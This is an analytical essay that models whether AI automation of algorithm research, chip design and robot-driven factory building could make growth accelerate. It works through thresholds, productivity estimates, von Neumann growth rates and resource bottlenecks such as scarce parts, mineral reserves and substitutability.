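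Against this pessimistic view, Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips would search in a different direction, as university labs with few chips already do to some extent, and AI researchers could do the same.

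The reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find. Past discoveries were made while compute was growing, so we can't infer from them how much people would have discovered without that growth. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on how well algorithms carry over from small training runs to large ones. Testing this at the scale of today's best models would take as much compute as a leading developer uses to train one, so very few organisations could do it.

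### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues approach the problem from another direction. They ask how much a slightly better AI model would have to raise research effort for the loop to keep accelerating. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition is

*r* × *p* × *s* > 1

Here *p* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and *s* measures how many points a model gains from better algorithms. They take *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *s* at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With these values, *p* has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

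Suppose doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the next model's score by 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, research effort roughly doubles. With an *r* of 1, that is enough for efficiency to double again. If each point adds more than 15%, each round of the loop produces a larger gain than the one before.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

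Nobody has measured the effect of one more point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the recent past. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

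This is well below the threshold. At 15% per point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. At 9%, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 47%, which leads to another 0.56 doublings of efficiency. The next two rounds add 0.31 and 0.18. If an outside improvement doubled efficiency once, the loop would bring the total to about 2.3 doublings before fading out.

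### How far the estimate could be off

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on the self-reported fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, and the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used.

More importantly, the survey was about people's work, while the threshold applies to research as a whole. If labour accounts for a third of research, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%. Over 16 points, that works out to about 3% per point instead of 9%.

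On the other hand, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Suppose AI made the staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the sixteenth. Each of the first ten points would have added about 4%, and each of the last six 18%. The average would still be 9%, although the loop would already have passed the threshold.

The threshold also depends on *r*. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, while research inputs triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The estimate of 9% would then be high enough for the loop to accelerate. If efficiency only doubles each year, the threshold rises to 24%.

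However, the tenfold figure fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. If *s* is 6.5, a gain of 16 points corresponds to about 12 times as much effective compute. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a tenfold gain each year from better algorithms would leave almost no room for growth in training compute, which has risen four- to fivefold a year across the industry. At least one of these figures must be wrong or not apply to Anthropic.

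The value of *s* is uncertain too, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from models trained with different amounts of compute. They assumed that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as the equivalent extra compute would. If many algorithms help only at large scale, a developer with a fixed number of chips would gain fewer points from them, and each point would have to raise research effort by more than 15%.

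### Signs that AI contributes more each year

Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is growing. They observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could help much with research.

Figures from the developers are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by its AI and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. People have had a clear advantage in choosing what research to do next, so this improvement may matter more than faster coding.

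Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, especially since the company has had trouble reviewing it all. Even if the whole increase were a real gain in productivity, it would come to 14% per point over the same 16 points, still slightly below the threshold. The comparison begins before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so it probably covers more than 16 points, which would make the gain per point smaller.

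OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The share of its research compute that goes to AI coding has risen 100-fold, which suggests that AI is valuable but also means that research input is now growing faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up as well, *r* is now below 1, and each point would have to add more than 15%. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its research budget goes to this coding, so outsiders can't tell how large the correction should be.

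Tests of AI's research skills have given mixed results. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem. AI often fails at complicated debugging. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025), in which AI's research ideas received high ratings compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied AI's attempts at whole research projects and found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. AI may therefore greatly speed up some parts of research while people still have to do the parts that slow down the rest.

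### What happens when AI agents get a larger budget

In July 2026, METR tested whether AI agents keep finding improvements when they have more money to spend. The agents had to make the small language model NanoGPT train faster, a task similar to the one Trammell had suggested.

As Cunningham and colleagues describe the study, METR compared what people and agents achieved for the same cost. It estimated from interviews with contributors to the NanoGPT project that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' costs included the compute for running the AI and its experiments. The project's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to include.

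The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after spending reached a few thousand dollars in a run. People's returns fell much more slowly. METR calls the amount of spending at which people and agents achieve the same gain the *expenditure horizon*. Agents achieve more than people for the same money only below that amount.

For example, suppose an agent speeds up training by 1% for $500 and by 2% for $3,000, but then finds nothing more. People would need $2,500 for 1% and $5,000 for 2%, so the expenditure horizon would be $5,000. With a budget of $10,000, people could reach 4%, while the agent would still be at 2%.

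With a plateau like this, extra AI workers soon add little to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that extra workers can push the loop over the threshold even if better models alone are not enough. Suppose better models contribute 0.6 to the total and extra workers contribute 0.5. The sum is 1.1, and growth accelerates. If extra workers are only a fifth as useful for improving training, they contribute 0.1 and the sum falls to 0.7, which is below the threshold.

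METR's result comes from a single agent run on a single task, so it can't show how AI would do across AI research. People had also already worked on the NanoGPT project and may have found many of the easiest improvements. A new architecture or a new kind of training data could leave much more room for improvement, but testing it would probably take more compute than a small model needs.

The study also measured the effect of giving the same AI more money, not of replacing it with a better one. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the plateau is rising. If it rose quickly, better models could keep the loop going even though extra copies of any one model soon stopped being useful.

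## How fast machines could build more machines

If the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, better chips or more of them could still keep progress accelerating. AI can help with both by designing chips and directing the robots and factories that make them. Each round of these hardware loops takes longer than a round of the software loop, but there are good reasons to think the hardware loops are more likely to accelerate.

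### Designing better chips

In the chip-design loop, AI takes over the work of engineers who lay out circuits, develop manufacturing processes and improve the machines that print patterns on silicon. Factories make the new chips, which run more AI researchers for the same money, and those researchers work on the next design.

The case for acceleration depends on the unusually high return to chip research, *r*, of about 5, which means that each doubling of research effort has halved the cost of computing about five times. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) uses a figure from Bloom and colleagues that implies the same value.

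Davidson and Hadshar say that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. Suppose the first doubling after full automation still takes two years and AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With an *r* of 5, the second, third and fourth doublings would take 14, 8 and 4.5 months. But factories need about a year to make as many new chips as are already in use, so by the third doubling, better designs would arrive faster than anyone could manufacture them. From then on, the speed of the loop would depend mostly on building factories.

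The past figure probably also overstates what AI could achieve by itself. If advances borrowed from other industries account for half of the past gains, *r* falls from 5 to 2.5. Chip researchers also need clean rooms and trial production runs. If AI multiplies the researchers but not these resources, and the two matter equally, *r* falls to 1.25. If chips are also close enough to physical limits to halve the return once more, *r* is about 0.6 and the loop fades. The three halvings are illustrative, but they show that even an *r* of 5 doesn't guarantee acceleration.

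### Copying machines and improving them

The machine-production loop can keep growing without any research. As long as nothing runs short, having 1% more machines increases the production of new machines by 1%. The total elasticity is therefore exactly 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The software loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas just to reach that threshold. Machine production starts at the threshold, so even slow improvement can push it past.

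Growth keeps accelerating only if costs keep falling as the number of machines rises. Suppose the number of machines doubles every year. If engineers halve the cost of robots and everything else in the loop once, the doubling time falls from 12 months to six and stays there.

Costs have behaved this way in many industries, because producers learn from experience and larger markets pay for more research. Based on related industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first takes a year and the growth rate then rises smoothly.

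| Doubling | Costs never fall | Costs halve every 5 doublings | Costs halve every 3 doublings | Costs halve every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 12 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 4th | 12 | 7.9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10th | 12 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| First ten together | 120 | 70 | 52 | 24 |

The tenth doubling in the last column takes less than a day, which is impossible with anything like present factories. That column also has the weakest evidence. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots, and the one figure they list comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. The calculation also requires costs to fall for every machine in the loop. If robots became ten times cheaper but power stations didn't, power stations would soon account for most of the cost of growth.

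Even so, the threshold is easier to pass than in software. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. In their work on the three types of intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues think progress is more likely than not to accelerate once AI has fully automated the software loop, either alone or together with chip design. If AI also automates machine production, they think acceleration is very likely eventually. They base these judgements on evidence about diminishing returns. But they expect AI to automate machine production last, and each round of that loop takes the longest.

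### The fastest growth an economy can sustain

How quickly machines can copy themselves depends on every industry that supplies them. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce its own capital if it reinvests all its output. This rate is now called the *von Neumann growth rate*.

A simple example is an economy with only two goods, steel and machines. A machine can make 2 tonnes of steel or build 2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 3 tonnes of steel. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest when 75 of them make steel and 25 build machines. The 75 make 150 tonnes, which is what the other 25 need to build 50 new machines. The economy grows by 50% a year, or by 40% if a tenth of the machines wear out each year.

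Any other division is slower. With 50 machines on each job, there is only enough steel for 33 new machines. With 90 making steel and 10 building machines, there is plenty of steel, but the builders can make only 20.

A real economy has hundreds of industries that supply one another. Steelworks need electricity, and power stations need steel. Economists write the balance between them as

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

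Here *x* lists the output of every industry. Per unit of output, *A* records the goods each industry uses up, *D* the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it has to own. All output left after supplying inputs and replacements becomes new capacity. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* at which all industries can grow together without shortages or surpluses.

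### A doubling time of about a year

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026, revised in May). The US government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. Binder combined the tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one owns and how quickly it wears out. He assumed that robots and compute replace all workers and that technology does not otherwise change.

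The result depends on how many hours a week the equipment runs, and Binder compares four levels of use. The first is current operation. At full production, plants run at full capacity during their existing shifts. In emergency use, they run day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. At the theoretical maximum, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table shows the doubling time in years for each level.

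| Use of equipment | Free labour | Robots and compute at expected costs | Robots and compute at ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full production | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Emergency | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but machines would still need to cool and tools would still wear out. He finds comparable growth rates for other industrial countries.

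Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because it can't manufacture workers to staff new factories. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

### Why cheap robots are not enough

A robot that works as well as a person, around the clock, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. If its body cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

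The computers that replace workers could pay for themselves even sooner. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, with an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many and costs around $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Since people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server could do the thinking of about 130 workers. Binder estimates that it would pay for itself in about a week. At $30 an hour, it would take nearly three weeks, but either is far shorter than the time it takes to build a factory.

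A robot can earn back its cost in six weeks by working in a factory that already exists, but that doesn't mean robots can double their number every six weeks. To double everything, they also have to build new factories, power stations and steelworks, which are worth much more than the robots. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction accounts for about 20%, compared with 5% in the United States today, and machinery for 17%, compared with 1%.

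Higher labour costs would slow growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes a table in which a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time under emergency use from 0.88 years to 1.5, slowing growth by about 40%. Binder nevertheless writes that such a rise wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. The economy would still double far faster than any has before.

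### Waiting for factories

These doubling times assume that new equipment is useful immediately. But most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish large buildings in three to six months. Builders use some materials at the start and others just before the end, so the average delay before materials become useful is about half the construction time.

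An economy loses more output to delays when it grows quickly, because the materials in an unfinished building could have produced something else in the meantime. With average delays of about a month for equipment and six months for buildings, the doubling time under emergency use rises from 10.5 months to nearly 13. With a two-year delay for buildings, it rises to about 17 months.

Delays also limit how much better technology can achieve. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a simple economy that has one kind of capital. If a unit of capital can produce *a* units of new capital a year and each takes *T* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

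*g* = *a* × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>

The table applies this equation with an average delay of six months.

| New capital per unit of capital per year | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 14 months |
| 1.6 | 5.2 months | 8.5 months |
| 8 | 1 month | 3.5 months |

Making the machines ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only fourfold if factories still take as long to build. In the earlier calculation, falling costs made each doubling quicker than the last. Construction time would greatly weaken that acceleration, but not stop it, unless builders also kept finding ways to finish factories sooner.

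### Consumption

Binder's combined estimate allows for construction delays, poorer ores and costlier energy. If the economy reinvests everything, it doubles every 1.2 years under emergency use and every nine months if equipment never stops. But people will want some of the output for themselves. With a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against later, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

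How much an economy would save is hard to predict. Binder expects competition to push savings up. If two equally large countries could grow at his rates, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. But countries that agreed to limit this competition, or people who feared they might not live to enjoy the results, could choose to consume more.

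### Starting with the wrong industries

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy with the ideal mix of industries, and today's economies are far from that mix. The United States has plenty of restaurants and offices but produces too few machine tools and too little metal to double its capital in a year. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses this objection.

The two-good economy shows why the wrong mix of machines delays growth without preventing it. Suppose it starts with 50 machines that can only make steel and 50 that can only build machines, and that none wear out. The first year's steel is enough for 33 new machines, which all go into steelmaking. In the second year the economy can build 56 more, which also make steel. Growth rises from 33% in the first year to 42% in the second and 49% in the third, close to the maximum of 50%.

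Binder makes the same kind of calculation for 71 groups of US industries. In the model, a planner decides which industries to expand while keeping consumption at today's level. Binder tracks utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and energy production grows more slowly than the other industries that matter most. The table shows how many years after full automation utilities would reach each size, assuming no construction delays.

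| Energy output compared with today | Current use of equipment | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals can double within months because the economy starts with far less of them than it needs. With an average construction delay of half a year and a savings rate of 50%, energy output takes 4.3 years to double under emergency use and another 2.3 years to double again. With a one-year delay and a savings rate of 30%, the first doubling of energy output takes almost seven years.

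Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most. People still use most of them, and many of the rest are houses or shops that contain little of use to a factory.

Binder also considers investors who build a separate robot economy alongside the existing one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years, because seven annual doublings make up a 128-fold difference. A small group with the right technology could therefore start the process without converting the whole economy.

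The planner in the main calculation has perfect foresight. Real investors would make mistakes, wait for permits and compete for the same machine tools, so the dates are closer to the fastest possible transition than to a forecast. But companies would probably have started building robots and factories before AI could do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

### Factories designed for machines

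Binder's first two calculations assume that machines replace people without changing how factories work. In the third, he asks how much faster the economy could grow by using methods that already exist but make more sense when labour is cheap. Companies wouldn't need offices, payroll systems or cabs for drivers. Removing costs of this kind would shorten the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5.

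They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would do nearly all its work after it had become a negligible part of the capital stock. A cheaper machine that lasted ten years would be a better investment.

If labour were free, some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people and used less machinery per tonne of steel than one does now, which made sense when labour was cheap. Binder calculates that the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved since then. He estimates that combining old and new methods with better management and shorter-lived equipment would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

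These gains are less certain than the first estimate. Binder is confident that machines wouldn't need offices, but much less sure how flimsy a useful machine can be. Old and new products are also hard to compare, and he found only 97 industries whose goods are similar enough.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar describe how the change might unfold in practice, in three stages.

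In the first, AI directs human workers. People could wear cameras and microphones while AI advised them on each task and coordinated whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double output per worker, that better-run firms could triple it, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. They put the overall gain at about tenfold. The physical technology already exists, and the AI would only need to give very good advice.

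But the gain could be much smaller. The best firms may be better partly because they have better workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the same advantage twice. In the data Binder uses, plants need to produce roughly 50% more than average from the same inputs to rank in the top tenth, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Human workers would also need more machines and materials to produce ten times as much.

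In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories full of machines make all the parts for more such factories, so no individual robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year.

One way to estimate how fast machines could build more machines is to compare the value factories produce with the value of their capital. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take roughly two years to produce value equal to that capital. Human labour accounts for about half the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. They also think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

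The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, starts from a robot's earnings. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. New factories would raise the cost, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design shortens it to about one year.

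The agreement with Binder's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two results aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They also give their own conclusion as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything, atom by atom if necessary. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit on how fast such machines could multiply. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

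They also extrapolate the learning rates of existing industries from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number they think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. If costs fell tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production, the doubling time would shrink from a year to a few hours. But this estimate extrapolates the trend over nine orders of magnitude and leaves out factories and power stations. Fruit flies show that small things can copy themselves quickly when food is plentiful, but not that anyone can design a fly-sized machine that also builds chip factories.

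The first stage relies on existing equipment and untested AI management. The estimate of yearly doubling in the second stage uses measured costs of existing factories but assumes robots that nobody has built yet. The third stage depends almost entirely on inventions that may not be possible.

### Who would buy the output

A lack of consumer demand wouldn't necessarily stop this growth, because most of the output of a fast-growing economy wouldn't go to consumers. Robot factories would buy steel and machine tools, and steelworks would buy robots. This can continue for as long as investors expect someone to value what the factories eventually produce.

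Binder argues that there would be demand for far more physical goods. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products. He expects physical goods to become more expensive early in the boom, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers.

But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, so at Binder's rates the economy could get there about a decade after full automation. People would also have to be able to pay, and those who had lost their wages would need another source of income. Growth beyond tenfold would need new wants, or buyers whose demand has no natural limit, such as countries in an arms race. Binder expects such rivalry to keep the process going even if some governments ban it, because any country that allowed it would soon be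 much richer. Competition makes a ban harder but not impossible, particularly if only a few countries can make the necessary chips.

### Robots that can do the work

The most important assumption is that machines can do all the physical work. Robots are not close to building a steelworks without human help. By August 2026, according to Binder, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell a full-size one for $20,000.

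Binder thinks the missing part is control, not hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery. If AI could do every job that people can do from a computer, he argues, it could also operate such machines. Most robots wouldn't need to look human, and many would be arms on factory floors or self-driving excavators.

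Remote control shows that machines can do skilled work when a person guides them. But people used it mainly where they couldn't be present, which suggests that it was slow or expensive. A machine that performs surgery for an hour under close supervision may not be reliable enough to work for years in a mine. Binder's case with tenfold costs covers robots that are expensive or slow, but not tasks that robots can't do at all.

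He also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow up to 20-fold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, and he expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then. The argument works if people can learn those tasks and live near enough to do them, but not if the tasks require rare skills.

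Building enough robots would also be hard. In Binder's transition, more than 20 million are at work after about four years of emergency use. Reaching that number from fewer than 100,000 humanoids would require a doubling about every six months. Binder cites an Epoch AI analysis in which mature kinds of robot doubled every 10 to 16 months, though Epoch also considered production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged. Existing industrial robots could do part of the work, so the gap between required and past growth is smaller than these numbers suggest.

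If robots improve much more slowly than other AI, growth may stall for a while. The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses a model, co-written by Konrad Kording, that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In the model, output and wages level off even if AI grows without limit, because extra intelligence adds less and less without more physical capacity to use it. The machine-production loop would remove that limit only once machines could expand the physical sector themselves.

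In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair reading, since Binder's calculation starts after full automation. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder also acknowledges that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck in chip production.

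## How one scarce input can end exponential growth

The von Neumann growth rate applies only if every industry can expand in step with the others. If chip factories or the makers of some other essential part can't keep up, growth falls below that rate and may stop compounding. How much it slows depends on whether the scarce input has a fixed yearly supply, comes from a limited deposit or only gets more expensive, and on whether producers can switch to something else.

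### A part that arrives at a constant rate

Suppose every robot needs a precision gearbox that robots can't yet make, and human workers produce a million gearboxes a year. There are a million robots at the start, and their number would double every year if there were enough gearboxes.

| End of year | Robots with unlimited gearboxes (millions) | Robots with a million gearboxes a year (millions) | Growth during the year with the shortage |
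|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 10% |

If suppliers make *F* gearboxes a year and each robot needs *q* of them, the number of robots rises by *F*/*q* a year. More robots don't produce more gearboxes, so growth is linear. If robots and their gearboxes wear out after ten years, the number of robots can't stay above 10*F*/*q*, because at that point every new gearbox goes into a replacement. If *F*/*q* is 1 million, the limit is 10 million robots.

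If the supply of gearboxes is fixed, the number of robots can keep doubling every year only if engineers halve the number of gearboxes per robot every year. After ten years, each gearbox would have to serve about a thousand times as many robots as it did at the start. If the supply grows by 5% a year instead, the number of robots will eventually grow by 5% a year too.

A fixed supply doesn't limit growth until the robots use all of it. If they need only 1% of the world's gearboxes at first, the robots' owners can outbid other buyers, and the number of robots can grow 100-fold before reaching that limit. At one doubling a year, that takes less than seven years.

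Fast exponential growth can reach even a very high resource limit within years. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. But 5,000-fold growth takes only a little over 12 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in about 12 years, although by then it would be thousands of times the size of today's.

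### A deposit of fixed size

Some inputs are limited in total rather than per year. Suppose the known reserves of a mineral would last *S* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate *g*. Total use over *T* years is then (*e*<sup>*gT*</sup> − 1)/*g* times this year's use. Setting that equal to *S* gives the time until the reserves run out:

*T* = ln(1 + *gS*)/*g*

Doubling every year corresponds to a *g* of 0.69. The table compares it with growth of 3% a year.

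| Reserves, in years of present use | Years they last at 3% growth | Years they last if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 4.8 |
| 400 | 86 | 8.1 |
| 40,000 | 236 | 14.8 |

If use doubles every year, a deposit a thousand times as large lasts only ten years longer, because ten doublings multiply use about a thousandfold. For the same reason, if geologists' estimates of reserves were wrong by a factor of two, the date the deposit runs out would change by only about a year.

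The formula fits fuels best, because burning uses them up. Metals mostly stay in the machines made from them, and recyclers can recover them when the machines wear out. A limited deposit of metal therefore caps the number of machines at the size of the deposit divided by the metal in each machine. Recycling can keep the economy running at that level but can't take it any higher, because the metal for additional machines would have to come from machines still in use.

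Better technology can make reserves last forever if it reduces total use quickly enough. If reserves equal 40 years of current use, total use has to fall by 2.5% a year. If the number of machines doubles every year, the amount of the mineral that each new unit of output requires has to fall by about 51% a year. That is barely harder than halving the gearboxes per robot, but engineers would have to sustain that rate indefinitely.

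Reserves, however, include only what companies can profitably mine with present technology, so they grow when prices rise, prospectors find new deposits or mining methods improve. Humphreys contrasts the "fixed stock" view of depletion with an "opportunity cost" view, in which what matters is how much else people must give up to get another tonne. Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French research institute Ifri, use copper to illustrate how reserves have grown even as people mined them. They report that metals have become more expensive but remained broadly affordable.

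This is good evidence against treating today's reserves as the total supply in the formula, but weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year. Arndt and Philibert conclude that there is enough copper, but they expect demand to grow at close to the rate of recent decades, which is far slower. During an industrial explosion, reserves would also have to double every year to stay at 40 years of use.

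### Poorer ores and more expensive mines

On the opportunity-cost view, depletion means that extraction takes more and more capital. When an ore contains half as much metal, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice the machinery. Smelting costs change little, because mines deliver a concentrate of about the same quality whatever ore they start with.

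The effect on growth depends on mining's share of all capital. If that share is *s* and mining becomes *m* times as capital-hungry, total capital needs rise by a factor of

1 + *s*(*m* − 1)

If *s* is 3% and *m* is 3, capital needs rise by only 6%, and an economy that doubled every 12 months now doubles about every 12.7 months. A one-time 6% improvement in the productivity of all machines would offset this. The growth rate would halve only if mining came to need 34 times as much capital for the same output.

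Binder similarly argues that because mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. But mining takes a lot of equipment, so its share of output is a poor measure of how much a fast-growing economy depends on it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he recalculates the von Neumann growth rate with mining, oil and gas 2 to 20 times as capital-intensive. The next table gives his results as a percentage of the original growth rate, alongside those of the simple formula.

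| Rise in capital needs of extraction | Growth rate if mining is 3% of capital | Growth rate in Binder's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% | 88% |
| 5 times | 89% | 63% |
| 10 times | 79% | 41% |
| 20 times | 64% | 21% |

The simple formula would match Binder's results only if extraction made up 13% to 20% of capital. Most of the difference comes from oil and gas. Binder's conclusion therefore holds for metals, but not for an economy that keeps relying on fossil fuels. For metals, a tenfold increase would slow growth by only about 12%.

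An input's small share of capital also grows if the input keeps getting harder to produce. Suppose mining starts with 3% of all capital, and the capital it needs per unit of economic output doubles each time the economy doubles. The economy's total capital needs per unit of output are then less than twice as high after five doublings but about 32 times as high after ten, when nearly all capital is in mining. To prevent this, mining technology has to improve about as quickly as the ores get worse.

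### Whether producers can use something else

The gearbox example assumes that nothing can replace a gearbox. Economists call this production in fixed proportions, meaning that the mix of inputs can't change. In practice, producers can often use a different material, redesign the product or spend more on other inputs to save the scarce one.

Trammell and Korinek analyse a middle case, using the *Cobb-Douglas* equation:

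*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>0.95</sup> × *W*<sup>0.05</sup>

*Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is the stock of machines (including the robots that replace workers), and *W* is the fixed resource, such as land. The exponent of 0.05 means the resource always receives 5% of income, however scarce it gets. This value was chosen because natural resources now earn less than 5% of income and their share isn't noticeably rising.

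When *K* doubles and *W* doesn't, output rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.95</sup>, or 1.93, instead of 2. Each machine then contributes about 3.4% less to building new ones, so the growth rate falls by the same percentage. After ten doublings, the growth rate is still 71% of its original value.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace the resource. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for fixed proportions. The table shows the growth rate as a percentage of its starting value, for a resource that initially receives 5% of income and is already fully used. It assumes that machines don't wear out and technology doesn't improve.

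| Doublings of the machine stock | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 13% |
| 5 | 84% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 71% | 2% | 0.1% |

With a σ of 0, compounding stops at once. Output can't rise, so the economy builds the same number of machines each year, and the extra machines are idle. With a σ of 0.5, the first doubling looks almost the same as in the Cobb-Douglas case, but output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. The resource's share of income rises from 5% to 63% after five doublings and 98% after ten. We therefore can't tell much from a small share today about how an economy would fare after several doublings, unless we also know σ.

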